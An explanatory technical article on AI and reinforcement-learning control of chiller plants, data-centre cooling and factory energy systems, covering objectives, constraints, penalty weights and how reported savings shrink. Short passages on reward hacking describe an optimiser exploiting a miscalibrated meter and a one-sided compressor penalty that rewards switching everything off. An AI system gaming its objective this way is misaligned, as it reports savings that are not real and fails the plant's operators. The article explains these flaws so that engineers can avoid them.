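# AI optimisation of industrial plants for energy and cost: how it works, why it finds unexpected solutions, and what a narrow objective omits

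## How an industrial plant is controlled and where AI enters

An industrial plant is a group of machines that work together on a continuous task, such as refining oil, making steam or cooling a building. People run it by adjusting settings such as temperature, pressure, flow and the number of machines switched on. In AI optimisation, a system trained on data chooses or proposes some of these settings so that the plant uses less energy or costs less to run. This changes only how the existing machines share the work.

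The example here is the water-cooled chiller plant, which makes cold water to air-condition large buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial in which Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind and the cooling company Trane gave a learning system control of two such plants, one on a university campus and one in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The system saved about 9% of the energy at one site and 13% at the other, compared with Trane's own control rules.

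### The layers of control

*Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) defines control as actively using a plant's inputs to counteract disturbances, so that its outputs stay close to their setpoints. A setpoint is the target value for an output, such as a water temperature of 7 °C.

At the bottom of the hierarchy sit the field devices: sensors that measure, and valves and motors that act. Above them come the regulatory loops. As AIChE's *Understand Advanced Process Control* (2016) explains, a loop joins a sensor, a controller and an actuator. The controller compares the measurement with the setpoint and computes a correction, and the actuator carries it out. Most loops use the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) formula, in which the correction depends on the error *e* between setpoint and measurement:

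u = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃ de/dt

The three terms of a PID controller respond to the present error, its accumulated past and its rate of change. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) estimates that about five billion PID loops are running worldwide. In a chiller plant, one of these loops keeps the water leaving a chiller at 7 °C, whether or not the building needs water that cold.

That choice belongs to supervisory control, the layer that picks the setpoints and decides which machines run. In refineries it often takes the form of model predictive control (MPC), which uses a model to plan several steps ahead, applies the first step, then plans again. Above supervisory control there may be an economic optimisation layer, for which Skogestad gives the cost as the price of feed and energy minus the value of the products. Skogestad notes that industry usually has no separate layer for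 this, so people optimise by hand or engineers build the optimisation into the control logic. Production planning is the next layer up and decides what to make and when. A chiller plant has hardly any production planning, since the building determines how much cooling it must deliver.

Each layer should respond four to ten times more slowly than the one below it. Skogestad derives the factor of four from a loop that approaches a new setpoint exponentially. After four time constants, the loop has covered 1 − e⁻⁴, or 98%, of the distance, so the layer above acts on a plant that has settled. At a ratio of three or less, the layers start to disturb one another. In the Google and Trane trial, the learning system sent new settings every five minutes, roughly the time a change in water flow takes to have an effect.

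An interlock is an independent protection that stops or blocks equipment whatever the controller commands. A Trane chiller manual describes a typical one: the chiller will not run unless a flow switch confirms that water is moving. ASHRAE's *Liquid-Chilling Systems*, a handbook chapter from the American society of heating and cooling engineers, calls for a low-temperature safety control to prevent freezing in the chiller. Under HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from the British safety regulator, engineers rate a safety-related system that acts no more than once a year by the probability that it fails when needed. An optimising controller that runs the plant closer to its limits may trigger a protection more often than the protection's designers assumed.

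### From the room to the outside air

Fans blow warm room air across coils that carry chilled water. The air leaves cooler and drier, and the water returns to the plant warmer. In the chiller, the water gives its heat to a refrigerant, which evaporates. A compressor then squeezes the vapour until it is hot enough to pass the heat to a separate circuit, the condenser water. Pumps send this water to a cooling tower, where fans draw outside air past it and some of the water evaporates, carrying the heat away.

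Evaporation can cool the water only to the wet-bulb temperature, which is the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. This temperature is lowest in cool, dry air. On cold days some plants can switch off the compressors and use the outside air for cooling, which engineers call free cooling.

At one of the two sites, Luo and colleagues gave the learning system twelve settings:

| Setting | Range |
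|---|---|
| Water temperature leaving each of three chillers (three settings) | 40–52 °F (4–11 °C) |
| Chillers running with compressors | 0–3 |
| Chillers in free cooling | 0–3 |
| Chilled water temperature in free cooling | 42–52 °F (6–11 °C) |
| Cooling towers running | 1–3 |
| Cooling tower water temperature | 40–100 °F (4–38 °C) |
| Condenser water flow | 700–5,400 US gallons a minute (44–341 litres a second) |
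| Condenser water pumps running | 1–3 |
| Pressure difference that drives chilled water round the building | 12.5–20 psi (86–138 kPa) |
| Chilled water pumps running | 1–3 |

Almost none of these has a best value independent of the others. Warmer chilled water and colder condenser water both reduce the compressor's work, because each narrows the temperature difference it has to work against. ASHE's *Chilled Water Plant Optimization* (2022), a checklist for hospital engineers, gives a rule of thumb of 1.5% saved per degree on each. But warmer chilled water absorbs less heat per litre in the coils, so the pumps have to move more of it, and the tower fans use more power to make the condenser water colder.

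Fan power rises with the cube of fan speed, so a fan at 80% speed draws about half its full power (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Total power is therefore lowest at the condenser water temperature where a little more fan power would save exactly as much compressor power. That temperature changes with the load, the humidity and the number of machines running. In the trial, the learning system set colder condenser water on average than Trane's rules did, and the plant used less total power when it did so.

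Gao, in *Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization*, reports the reverse. At a Google data centre, raising two cooling-water setpoints, including the tower's, by 3 °F lowered the power usage effectiveness (PUE) by about 0.005. PUE is a data centre's total energy divided by the energy its computers use, so the best possible value is 1. The two findings are compatible because Gao's improvement came in the hours when the towers did all the cooling. No compressor was running then, so colder water could not save compressor energy.

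The number of machines running affects energy use in a similarly complicated way. If two towers split the airflow that one would have handled, each can run its fan at half speed and draw an eighth of the power, so together they use a quarter of the power of the single tower. This is a reason to run more towers. For chillers, the best number depends on the load. Luo and colleagues found that in mild weather, two chillers used more energy than one at a load of 200 tons (a ton of cooling is about 3.5 kW), but less than one at 800 tons.

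### Why fixed rules leave energy unused

Most chiller plants run on a rule-based controller, which follows fixed rules written by engineers. Energy Code Ace's *NA7.5.16 Condenser Water Temperature Reset Controls Acceptance* describes a common rule, keeping the condenser water a fixed amount, for instance 7 °F, above the outdoor wet-bulb temperature. ASHRAE's *Addendum x to Guideline 36-2018* (2021) gives 60 °F as a typical ceiling for the chilled water setpoint and advises a lower one where the chillers or coils require it.

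Operators can read such rules and predict what they will do, but each rule uses the same number all year. The 7 °F rule adjusts for the weather but not for the load or the number of chillers running. The plant also changes with age, so numbers that suited it when clean in spring may be wrong by autumn. Scale, dirt and biofilm build up on the heat exchangers over months and years, lowering efficiency, which jumps back when someone cleans them. Temperature sensors drift, then shift abruptly when a technician recalibrates them.

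Retuning by hand is slow because the settings interact. Even if each continuous setting can take only four values, Luo and colleagues count about ten million combinations before any limits rule some out, which is too many to try on an occupied building. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, add that every data centre has its own layout and surroundings, so a model tuned for one may not suit another.

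Simple rules can still be optimal in some cases. *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (Skogestad, 2026) gives the example of a cow barn with a single fan, which normally runs at 50%. Carbon dioxide must stay below 1,000 ppm and the temperature between 5 and 20 °C. Three simple controllers each compute the fan speed that would satisfy one of these limits, and selectors set the actual speed by passing on the larger or smaller of their inputs. The carbon dioxide limit takes priority because bad air harms the cows more than cold does. This scheme is optimal at steady state for the given limits and priorities, and needs no model of the barn. Skogestad writes that he, too, used to consider such schemes old-fashioned.

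The barn suits this treatment because the difficult part is working out which limit applies. When none applies, the fan returns to 50%, a value that someone had to supply, though Skogestad allows that it could come from a separate optimisation. A chiller plant spends much of its time with no limit applying, because the cheapest condenser water temperature often lies well inside its permitted range. That temperature also keeps changing. A learned model can probably add the most to a well-built set of rules under these conditions.

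### The terms of the problem

An optimiser is any system that searches for the settings that minimise or maximise a quantity, called the objective. In the trial, the objective was the chiller plant's energy use.

A constraint is a limit that the solution must satisfy. An action constraint limits the settings, such as allowing no chiller setpoint above 42 °F. Software can guarantee this by never sending a higher setpoint. An observation constraint limits what the plant does in response, such as keeping a supply water sensor's reading at or below 45 °F. Nobody can guarantee that in advance, because the weather and the building also affect the reading, so the optimiser has to predict it.

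The AI system needs a model that predicts the result of a proposed set of settings from the plant's present state. The model in the trial used 50 sensor measurements and the 12 settings to predict energy use and each reading that had to stay within limits. A policy maps readings to settings. For example, a policy might specify two chillers for a load of 800 tons on a mild afternoon. The engineers' fixed, handwritten rules are also a policy.

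Reinforcement learning (RL) is a method for learning which actions bring the highest total reward over time, either by trial or from recorded trials. The reward is the score for a single step. Luo and colleagues used the negative of the energy consumed in each five minutes, so lower consumption scored higher. The total matters more than any one step because some actions have lasting effects. Stopping a chiller saves power immediately, but the building may need it again within the hour.

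The engineers also wanted to avoid frequent stopping and starting, so they added a constraint that allowed a chiller to switch no more than once every two hours. Without this constraint, the switching would have been an omitted variable, meaning something the designers care about that appears in neither the objective nor the constraints. An exploit is a solution that scores well because of a flaw in the objective, the model or the measurement. AI researchers also call it specification gaming or reward hacking. For example, if the power meter on one chiller read 10% low, an optimiser could shift load onto that chiller and show a saving that did not appear on the electricity bill.

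Any claimed saving depends on a baseline, which is the energy the plant would have used, or the money it would have spent, without the optimiser. Nobody can meter this baseline directly, because the plant cannot run both with and without the optimiser in the same hour.

### Advice, direct control and offline search

In advisory mode, the optimiser recommends changes and people carry them out. Google's data centres began this way, with operators checking each recommendation before making the change. According to DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, the operators learned some useful practices from the system but found that its recommendations took too much effort and supervision to carry out.

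In closed-loop control, the optimiser changes the settings itself. According to DeepMind, every five minutes its software reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and sends the best permitted combination to the site, where the local control system checks it against its own limits before acting on it. A closed loop also needs a fallback controller, which takes over when the optimiser is switched off or breaches a limit. The existing rules served as the fallback both at Google's data centres and in the Trane trial.

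Offline search involves no live connection to the plant. Engineers search a model for a better design, configuration or control program, examine the result, and install it if they approve. Often they search a surrogate model, a fast learned approximation of a slow simulation or of the plant itself. Gao's neural network approximated the plant itself, so that operators could try out configurations without touching the equipment. He trained and tested it on about two years of readings, 184,435 samples with 19 inputs each. The risk is the simulation-to-reality gap, the difference between how a controller performs in simulation and on the real plant. Gao's network had an average error of 0.004 in PUE, nearly as large as the 0.005 improvement it predicted for the warmer water, so the three weeks of operation at the higher temperature are better evidence than the prediction.

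### A short history

Google made Gao's network public in May 2014, and Kava (2014), in *Better data centers through machine learning*, described it as one engineer's side project. The Register (2014) pointed out that Google was not the first to apply neural networks to data centre monitoring. By 2016 DeepMind and Google had a system that recommended settings to operators, for which Evans and Gao reported a 40% cut in cooling energy, and direct control followed in 2018. Luo and colleagues then applied the method to commercial buildings, where demand changes faster and the optimiser must manage several chillers. *Increasing the energy efficiency of a data center based on machine learning* reports similar use of learned models to optimise cooling setpoints at Tencent's data centre in Tianjin. Among process plants, MPC was already common in refining and petrochemicals by the end of the 1980s,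 though Skogestad finds that it spread to other process industries far more slowly than people expected. For chemical and biochemical plants, *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes how learning could supply the setpoints in place of the economic optimisation layer, or the feedback law in place of MPC.

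## Choosing a process and estimating the possible saving

An AI optimiser is best suited to a process with a large energy bill, several settings that affect one another, conditions that keep changing, and sensors that work. The process should also be one that normally stays well within its limits and where a mistake does little harm. An engineer can check most of this from the plant's records before buying any software.

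### What makes a good candidate

*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Jadhav and Liu, 2026) simulates the water cooling of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Frontier gives off between 8 and 28 MW of heat, depending on what it is computing, but its pumps ran at nearly fixed speeds, moving about 200 kg of water a second in winter and 350–400 kg in summer. Jadhav and Liu calculate that the flow was 2.9 times the minimum needed to keep the equipment within its temperature limit.

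Much of the saving comes from slack, the gap between a process's normal operation and its limits. An optimiser has little room to improve a process that already runs at its limits. Some slack is deliberate, because it protects the plant when a pump fails or the load jumps, so the engineers have to decide how much to give up.

An optimiser suits a process whose settings interact and whose conditions change, because fixed rules work badly there, as in the chiller plant. At Frontier, the best flow depends on the temperature of the supply water, and both depend on the heat load and the weather. If none of these changed, an engineer could work out good settings once and leave them alone.

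The saving can also vary widely with conditions. Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, tested a learned controller on the dozens of air-cooling units for a large data centre's server floor. They compared it with the existing PID controllers using a cost formula that covered fan power and water use. With the servers above 70% of their maximum load and the incoming water above 20.5 °C, the learned controller's cost was 31% lower. With a lighter load and cooler water, its cost was 12% higher. The test compared one day of the new controller with one week of the old ones, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, an estimate of the yearly saving needs to account for how many hours the plant spends in each condition.

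A plant needs working sensors, but they do not guarantee useful data. Lazic and colleagues trained one model on a week of ordinary operating records and another on three hours of data collected while they varied the fans and valves at random. The week of records contained 56 times as much data but produced a worse model, and the controller that used it cost about 7% more to run. The old controllers had held conditions so steady that the records hardly showed what would happen if a setting changed. A plant with years of data may therefore still need some hours of experiments.

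Such experiments are acceptable only where a mistake does little harm. Lazic and colleagues kept each fan and valve within a known safe range and limited how much its setting could change in one step. An office that gets a degree too warm for half an hour recovers by itself, but an electricity grid may not recover so easily. The International Energy Agency (IEA) surveyed grid operators in 13 countries for *AI for energy optimisation* (2025) and found that 54% used AI to plan grid development but only 23% used it in real-time operation.

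### When a cheaper repair will do

Much of the slack at Frontier would disappear with one formula. The water leaves the computers warmer than it arrived, by an amount that depends on the heat and the flow. Rearranging that heat balance gives the smallest safe flow:

minimum flow = heat load ÷ (specific heat of water × permitted temperature rise)

An ordinary control system can calculate this every few minutes without machine learning. Frontier has three parallel branches, so the calculation must meet the limit in each one. In Jadhav and Liu's simulation, adjusting only the flow saved 20.4% of the cooling system's energy. Optimising the flow and supply temperature together saved 30.1%, or 27.8% with limits on how fast the equipment could change. Flow control alone achieved nearly three-quarters of the saving possible within those limits. Nobody has yet confirmed these figures on the real machine,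 but the comparison suggests trying the formula first.

A faulty sensor can waste as much energy as a bad rule. Suppose the water should warm by 10 °C, but the sensor on the return pipe reads 2 °C too high. A controller using this reading will let the water warm by only 8 °C, which takes 25% more flow. Pumps follow roughly the same cube law as fans, so they draw almost twice the power they need (1.25³ ≈ 1.95). Replacing the sensor solves this, whereas an optimiser trained on the faulty readings would keep pumping too much water.

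An engineer should repair the sensors and retune the existing control rules before estimating how much AI could save. Otherwise the estimate will include savings that the repairs and retuning could have achieved at much lower cost.

### How a headline percentage shrinks

Published savings usually refer to the part of the plant that the optimiser controls. The best-known example is Google's 2016 claim, in which Evans and Gao reported that DeepMind's system had reduced the energy used for cooling by up to 40%, which they equated to a 15% reduction in PUE overhead. This overhead is all the energy a data centre uses beyond what its computers use, including electrical losses as well as cooling. The two percentages imply that cooling made up three-eighths of the overhead (0.15 ÷ 0.40 = 0.375).

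A data centre whose computers draw 10 MW, with a PUE of 1.12, draws 11.2 MW in total, so its overhead is 1.2 MW. Cutting the overhead by 15% saves 0.18 MW, which is 1.6% of the site's energy, and lowers the PUE from 1.12 to about 1.10.

The Verge, in *Google uses DeepMind AI to cut data center energy bills*, reported instead that the system had cut power consumption "by 15 percent overall". In this example, that would be 1.68 MW, which is more than the entire overhead, so even a perfect cooling system could not save that much while the computers still drew 10 MW.

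The same 15% saves more at a less efficient site. *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, a later IEA report (Spencer, Singh and colleagues, 2026), estimates the average PUE of each type of data centre in 2025. The last two columns below are calculated from these estimates.

| Type of data centre | PUE in 2025 | Overhead as a share of site energy | Site energy saved by cutting overhead 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
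| Hyperscale (the largest operators) | 1.13 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Colocation (space rented to customers) and service providers | 1.49 | 33% | 4.9% |
| Enterprise (a company's own) | 1.89 | 47% | 7.1% |
| World average | 1.38 | 28% | 4.1% |

The last column assumes that every site could match Google's 15%, which nobody has shown, but it does explain why general statements about cooling are a poor basis for an estimate. In MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey puts cooling at around 10% of a data centre's energy use, while Jadhav and Liu put it at 30–40%. The higher range is impossible at a typical hyperscale site, where the whole overhead is under 12%. The site's own meters will show its actual cooling share. Koomey also thought the possible gains from optimising the computing were ten times those from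 cooling.

The 40% figure is hard to check. Jadhav and Liu write that it drew criticism for its lack of peer review and reproducibility, but the paper they cite for this, by Lazic and colleagues, contains no such criticism. It credits DeepMind with showing that machine learning can improve PUE, citing Gao's 2014 paper.

The objection is still fair, because an outsider could not have repeated Evans and Gao's calculation from what they published. Their article on DeepMind's website showed a graph of one "typical day" at one data centre, gave no figures for the weather or the computing load that day, and left the method to a later publication. They also described the saving both as "up to 40 percent" and as a 40% reduction that the system achieved consistently, which are different claims.

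A percentage saving can also be smaller in money than in the formula a controller minimises. Jadhav and Liu credit Lazic and colleagues with a 17.9% cost reduction, which matches the fall in their controller's cost formula. That formula used the squares of the fan and valve settings, which real bills do not. The same controller cut the dollar cost by 6%. A second version, which controlled the air temperature at the servers directly and could run closer to the limit, cut it by about 9%. Both dollar figures cover only the cost of cooling the server floor.

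### What the IEA estimates for industry

Spencer and colleagues estimate that AI could reduce energy costs by "3 to 10 percentage points" in energy-intensive industries such as steel and aluminium, but elsewhere in the report they write "3-10%", which is a different quantity. If energy makes up 30% of a product's cost, cutting the energy bill by 10% makes the product 3% cheaper. Taking 10 percentage points off the product's cost would require cutting the energy bill by a third. They almost certainly mean the percentage, because the case studies behind the estimate report single-digit savings.

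They also estimate that existing AI applications could save 13.5 exajoules (EJ) of energy a year by 2035 across industry, transport and buildings, if companies and governments overcome the barriers to wider use. That is about 3% of the roughly 450 EJ the world's energy users consume today. Industry accounts for 8 EJ of the saving.

The method dates from the IEA's 2025 work, which scaled up savings from published case studies to whole sectors, using assumptions about how many companies would adopt the technology. According to the IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation*, the calculation counts only existing applications and allows for regional differences in digital infrastructure.

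In one case study, ArcelorMittal cut energy use at a steel plant in Luxembourg by 3%. In another, a Czech cement plant used 2.2% less energy and spent 4.1% less on fuel. Some electronics and equipment factories improved their energy intensity by 25–42%, but they also introduced robots or digital twins (detailed simulations of the plant), so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from AI. Companies also have more reason to publish successes than failures, so the average case study probably shows a larger saving than a typical project would achieve.

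The 2025 report gave savings of 2–6% for energy-intensive industry, measured in energy use. The higher 2026 range is for energy costs and includes savings from using materials more efficiently. The estimate for industry as a whole is about 8 EJ in both reports. The higher range is therefore not evidence that the technology improved between the two reports.

These figures are all estimates of potential savings, and nobody has measured savings on this scale. The IEA leaves them out of the main scenarios in its *World Energy Outlook*. Spencer and colleagues say that extrapolating from case studies to whole sectors is uncertain, and that cheaper energy services could lead people to use more of them.

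The barriers are mostly practical. In the IEA's survey of energy companies, respondents most often named a lack of in-house digital skills as the greatest barrier. Others named data protection, the cost of implementation, resistance to change and doubt about the return on the investment. The survey did not cover manufacturers in general, but the 2025 report describes similar problems in smaller factories, which often lack the sensors and stored data an optimiser needs. According to that report, fewer than 20% of companies had introduced industrial AI tools.

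### Whether the saving pays for the project

The payback time is how long a project takes to earn back what it cost:

payback time = initial cost ÷ (yearly saving − yearly running cost)

In the 10 MW example, saving 0.18 MW all year comes to about 1,580 MWh, worth $126,000 at an assumed electricity price of $80 per MWh. Suppose that new sensors and data connections cost $60,000, that building, connecting and testing the optimiser costs $200,000, and that retraining and supervising the model costs $50,000 a year. The project then pays for itself in 3.4 years.

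The table compares this with three alternatives. Retuning the rules costs an assumed $30,000 and captures two-thirds of the saving, slightly less than the share in the Frontier simulation.

| Project | Yearly saving | Yearly running cost | Initial cost | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser, full saving | $126,000 | $50,000 | $260,000 | 3.4 years |
| Optimiser, half the expected saving | $63,000 | $50,000 | $260,000 | 20 years |
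| Retuned rules only | $84,000 | none | $30,000 | 4 months |
| Optimiser added after retuning | $42,000 | $50,000 | $260,000 | never |

Halving the saving makes the payback time almost six times as long, because the running cost stays the same. After retuning, the optimiser saves less than its supervision costs. A manager who saw only the first row would probably approve a project that loses money compared with the cheaper option.

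This result can reverse at a larger plant, because the engineering work does not grow in proportion to the plant's size. A 100 MW data centre with the same PUE would save $1.26 million a year, and even if every cost tripled, the optimiser would pay for itself in about eight months. If retuned rules had already achieved two-thirds of that saving, payback would still take less than three years. Steel and cement plants also have large energy bills, and many already have the necessary sensors and automatic controls. For the steel plant in Luxembourg, the IEA gives an estimated payback time of less than two years on a 3% saving.

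## Writing the objective and the constraints

Once a project looks likely to pay for itself, the engineers must specify what the optimiser should minimise, how far ahead it should plan and which limits it must stay within. If a building manager says that the water has to be cold enough, the engineers have to translate that into a maximum temperature, a sensor to measure it and a period over which the limit applies.

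### The general problem

Luo and colleagues wrote the cooling problem in a form that fits most plants. Stated in terms of energy instead of reward, it is:

minimise E[Σ γᵗeₜ], summed from t = 0 to T, by choosing the policy π

subject to x ≤ aₜ ≤ y at every step t

and c(sₜ, …, sₕ) ≤ u

| Symbol | Meaning | In the Google and Trane trial |
|---|---|---|
| π | The policy, which maps readings to settings | The learning system |
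| eₜ | Energy used in step t | The chiller plant's energy over five minutes |
| E | Expected value, an average over the weather and loads that might occur | Estimated by the learned model |
| γ | Discount factor, from 0 to 1; below 1, later energy counts for less | 1, so no discounting |
| T | How far ahead the energy counts | 15 minutes |
| aₜ | The settings | 12 settings |
| x, y | Lowest and highest permitted settings | For example 40 and 52 °F for a chiller |
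| sₜ | The sensor readings | 50 readings |
| c | A function of a series of readings | The highest or lowest reading of one sensor |
| h | How far ahead the limit on readings applies | 15 minutes |
| u | The limit itself | For example 45 °F |

Because E is an average, the optimiser will choose a policy with an occasional bad day if enough other days are slightly better. Suppose one policy uses 100 kWh every day, while another uses 90 kWh on nine days out of ten and 150 kWh on the tenth. The second has the lower expected use, 96 kWh a day, but an operator who pays extra for peak demand might still prefer the first.

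The choice of c determines which violations count. If a water sensor reads 44, 44, 48 and 44 °F, the average is 45 °F, which satisfies an upper limit of 45 °F, but the highest reading breaks it. Luo and colleagues used the highest reading for upper limits and the lowest for lower limits, so a five-minute violation counted even if the average over the quarter of an hour was within the limit.

The second line of the problem gives the action constraints. The third gives the observation constraints, which the optimiser can satisfy only to the extent that its predictions are accurate.

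A model needs a variable that can only be 0 or 1 to represent whether a machine is off or on. *Data Center Chiller Plant Optimization via Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Differentiable Predictive Control* (2026) multiplies the water flow through each chiller by such a variable, δ. Pump power is a constant times (flow × δ)³, so it falls to zero when the chiller is off. The model also includes the base power that a chiller needs to run, which is one reason two lightly loaded chillers can use more energy than one.

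### Energy, money or carbon

In an all-electric plant with a flat tariff, the plan that uses the least energy is also the cheapest, so the choice between the two objectives makes little difference. Energy was the natural choice for the Google and Trane trial. The two objectives lead to different plans when prices change during the day. Suppose a plant can produce its afternoon cooling with 100 kWh at 20 ct per kWh, or make ice the night before with 110 kWh at 12 ct. The ice costs €13.20 instead of €20 but uses 10% more energy. Whether it also causes more carbon emissions depends on which power stations run at night.

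A plant with several fuels has a further difficulty. Franzoso, Fambri and Badami (2026), in *Deep reinforcement learning control architectures for industrial multi-energy systems*, simulated a frozen-food factory that makes its own electricity and steam from gas. They used a purely monetary reward:

reward = electricity sales − gas − electricity purchases − maintenance

The factory paid roughly €200–250 per MWh for electricity and received €80–140 for what it sold. Under its existing rules, which did not account for this difference, it ran the gas engine at full load on weekdays and exported 5.8 GWh over the year. With the best learned controller, it exported 1.8 GWh, burned 14% less gas and cut its operating cost by 6.9%.

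Minimising energy instead of cost would have led to a slightly different answer. As a benchmark, Franzoso and colleagues calculated a near-optimal plan with perfect knowledge of future demand and prices, which cost €4.29 million. One of their learned controllers cost €4.32 million but used less net energy (gas plus electricity bought minus electricity sold), at 54.5 GWh against 55.3. This sum counts a unit of gas and a unit of electricity equally. If electricity counts double, because a power station burns about two units of fuel to make one unit of electricity, both plans come to 55.2 GWh. Anyone writing an energy objective for such a plant therefore has to choose a conversion factor between gas and electricity.

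Cost and carbon also moved in opposite directions in measurements from a real plant. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller for a research factory's heating network in Darmstadt, which has a boiler, heat storage and two gas-fired units that produce both heat and electricity. Over three days of real operation, the network cost 8.6 ct/kWh to run under the learned controller, against 8.3 under the existing rules. It was also less energy-efficient, but its emissions were slightly lower, at 276 g of CO₂ per kWh against 280.

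An operator could combine the two measures by putting a price on carbon. On these figures, the learned controller would do better on the combined measure only if that price were almost €800 a tonne or more. The test was short and the two runs began with different amounts of stored heat, so the exact price means little. The calculation is still worth doing routinely, because it turns a vague preference for lower emissions into a price that a manager can accept or reject.

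### Hard limits and penalties

A hard limit rules out every plan that breaks it. A penalty, also called a soft constraint, allows the plan but adds to its cost for each degree or bar beyond the limit, or for each extra start.

Hard limits work well for the settings the optimiser chooses. They work less well for the plant's response to those settings, because on a very hot day there may be no plan that satisfies every limit, and the optimiser then returns no plan. If breaking a limit adds a penalty to the objective instead, the optimiser can always return the least bad plan. But someone has to set the size of the penalty, and the optimiser will break the limit whenever doing so saves more than the penalty.

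The Darmstadt controller uses both. The manufacturer wants the heat and power units to run for at least three hours on average, so the software blocks any action that would stop a unit sooner. A penalty discourages shortfalls in the supply temperature. As a backup, the existing rules take over if the temperature in the middle of the buffer tank leaves the range of 45–85 °C during production.

In the three-day test, the learned controller's temperature shortfall was 3.5 °C, compared with 1.1 °C under the existing rules. This is only weak evidence against penalties, because in simulation the same reward had produced a smaller shortfall than the rules did. Lademann and colleagues point to the mismatch between the simulation and the plant.

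A plant's running costs can sometimes replace penalty weights, as they did in Franzoso and colleagues' work on the frozen-food factory. Grid electricity, steam generators, gas boilers and electric chillers make up any shortage there, so a bad decision lowers the reward by increasing the bill. The approach depends on the back-up equipment always working, which their simulation assumed.

Engineers should also expect the optimiser to run the plant close to its limits. Stobert, Lademann and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Strategy Optimization*, trained a controller for the central cooling system of a metalworking company. On the day they examined, it kept all three water circuits within their limits but warmer than the existing rules did, so the pumps, towers and chillers could run less. In simulation, the controller cut energy costs by 15.7% in a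 year it had not trained on. The reward did not penalise a temperature just inside the limit any more than one well below it. An engineer who sets 20 °C as a limit the water should never reach may therefore find the water at 19.9 °C for most of the day.

A penalty also has a direction, which is easy to get wrong. Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, trained a controller for three air compressors at a tool factory. Its reward is minus the sum of the electricity cost, a penalty for switching compressors too often, and this penalty for pressure:

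pressure penalty = α × max(0, actual pressure ÷ reference pressure − 1)

Bezold and colleagues say the penalty discourages deviations from the reference, but the formula is zero whenever the pressure is too low. Under the formula as written, the best policy would be to leave every compressor off. The factory would run out of compressed air, but the electricity cost and both penalties would be zero, which is the highest possible score.

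The trained controller did not do this, so the simulation presumably contained a lower limit that the published formula omits. The controller held a lower average pressure than the installed one and used about 4% less energy on the one representative day reported. Replacing the max(0, …) with an absolute value would penalise deviations in both directions. For the Darmstadt heating network, only temperatures below the target are a problem, so a one-sided penalty is correct there.

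### Choosing the weights

The usual way to combine requirements is a weighted sum, in which each requirement has a weight that converts it into the units of the objective. The following plans are invented, but their figures are of the same size as those from Darmstadt. Plan A costs 8.0 ct/kWh and falls 0.5 K short of the target temperature. Plan B costs 7.2 ct/kWh and falls 3 K short. With a penalty of w ct/kWh for each kelvin, their scores are:

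A: 8.0 + 0.5w

B: 7.2 + 3w

The scores are equal when 2.5w = 0.8, which gives w = 0.32. Plan B scores better below that weight, and plan A scores better above it. A hard limit of 2 K excludes plan B at any weight.

Now add plan C, which costs 7.7 ct/kWh and falls 2 K short.

| Plan | Cost (ct/kWh) | Shortfall | Score at w = 0.1 | Score at w = 0.32 | Score at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.0 | 0.5 K | 8.05 | 8.16 | 8.5 |
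| B | 7.2 | 3 K | 7.5 | 8.16 | 10.2 |
| C | 7.7 | 2 K | 7.9 | 8.34 | 9.7 |

No value of w makes C the best plan, because it beats A only when w is below 0.2 and beats B only when w is above 0.5. Yet C is a reasonable compromise, cheaper than A and warmer than B, and with a hard limit of 2 K it is the best of the three.

The alternative is to calculate a Pareto front, the set of plans that no other plan beats on one measure without losing on another. Here it would contain all three plans. A manager can then see that the last 1.5 K of warmth costs 0.3 ct/kWh and decide whether it is worth it. This works well for offline search, where people have time to compare designs. When a controller must act every few minutes, they don't have that time, so someone has to choose a point on the front, or a rule for choosing one, in advance.

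If the engineers use weights, they can at least limit the number of arbitrary ones. Lademann and colleagues kept electricity, gas and maintenance in money and weighted only the rest, such as temperature shortfalls and the number of starts. They used the existing rule-based controller as a reference for realistic weights. A plant's past decisions can also guide the weights. If its engineers once accepted an extra 0.4 ct/kWh to reduce the shortfall by 1 K, they valued that reduction at 0.4 ct/kWh or more, and at that weight plan A would win.

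Some requirements are hard to express this way. In simulation, the Darmstadt controller reduced the cost from 8.8 to 7.2 ct/kWh and the temperature shortfall from 1.1 to 0.9 K, so it would be better on those two measures however they were weighted. But the runtime of the heat and power units fell from 15.6 to 4.4 hours, which is still above the manufacturer's three-hour minimum, although longer runs mean less wear. Whether the plan is an improvement depends on the value of the eleven hours lost, which a minimum doesn't measure.

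Bezold and colleagues chose their weights by testing different pressure and switching penalties and keeping the combination that balanced efficiency with smooth operation. Moderate changes to the weights altered this balance but left the general strategy the same. Reusing their formula with a different step length would also alter the balance, because the electricity cost of each step is proportional to its length but the pressure penalty is not. Changing from 5-second to 10-second steps would leave the hourly electricity cost the same but halve the hourly pressure penalty, so the same α would protect the pressure half as strongly.

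Weights can also affect whether the system learns anything useful. *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control* (2025) warns that a heavy penalty on energy can make a robot worse at its task or prevent training from settling on a good policy. The same could happen with a plant controller, since early in training it can easily save energy by switching everything off.

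### How far ahead to look

Outcomes over a short horizon are easier to predict and to explain. Luo and colleagues chose a fixed horizon partly because facility managers understood it better than discounting. Fifteen minutes was enough for most of their settings, but too short for deciding how many chillers to run, because the system had to predict whether the remaining chillers could meet the cooling demand for the next two hours before it stopped one. The team used a separate set of handwritten rules for that decision. Choosing the order in which the chillers start would have needed a horizon of several weeks, so the team left it out of the trial.

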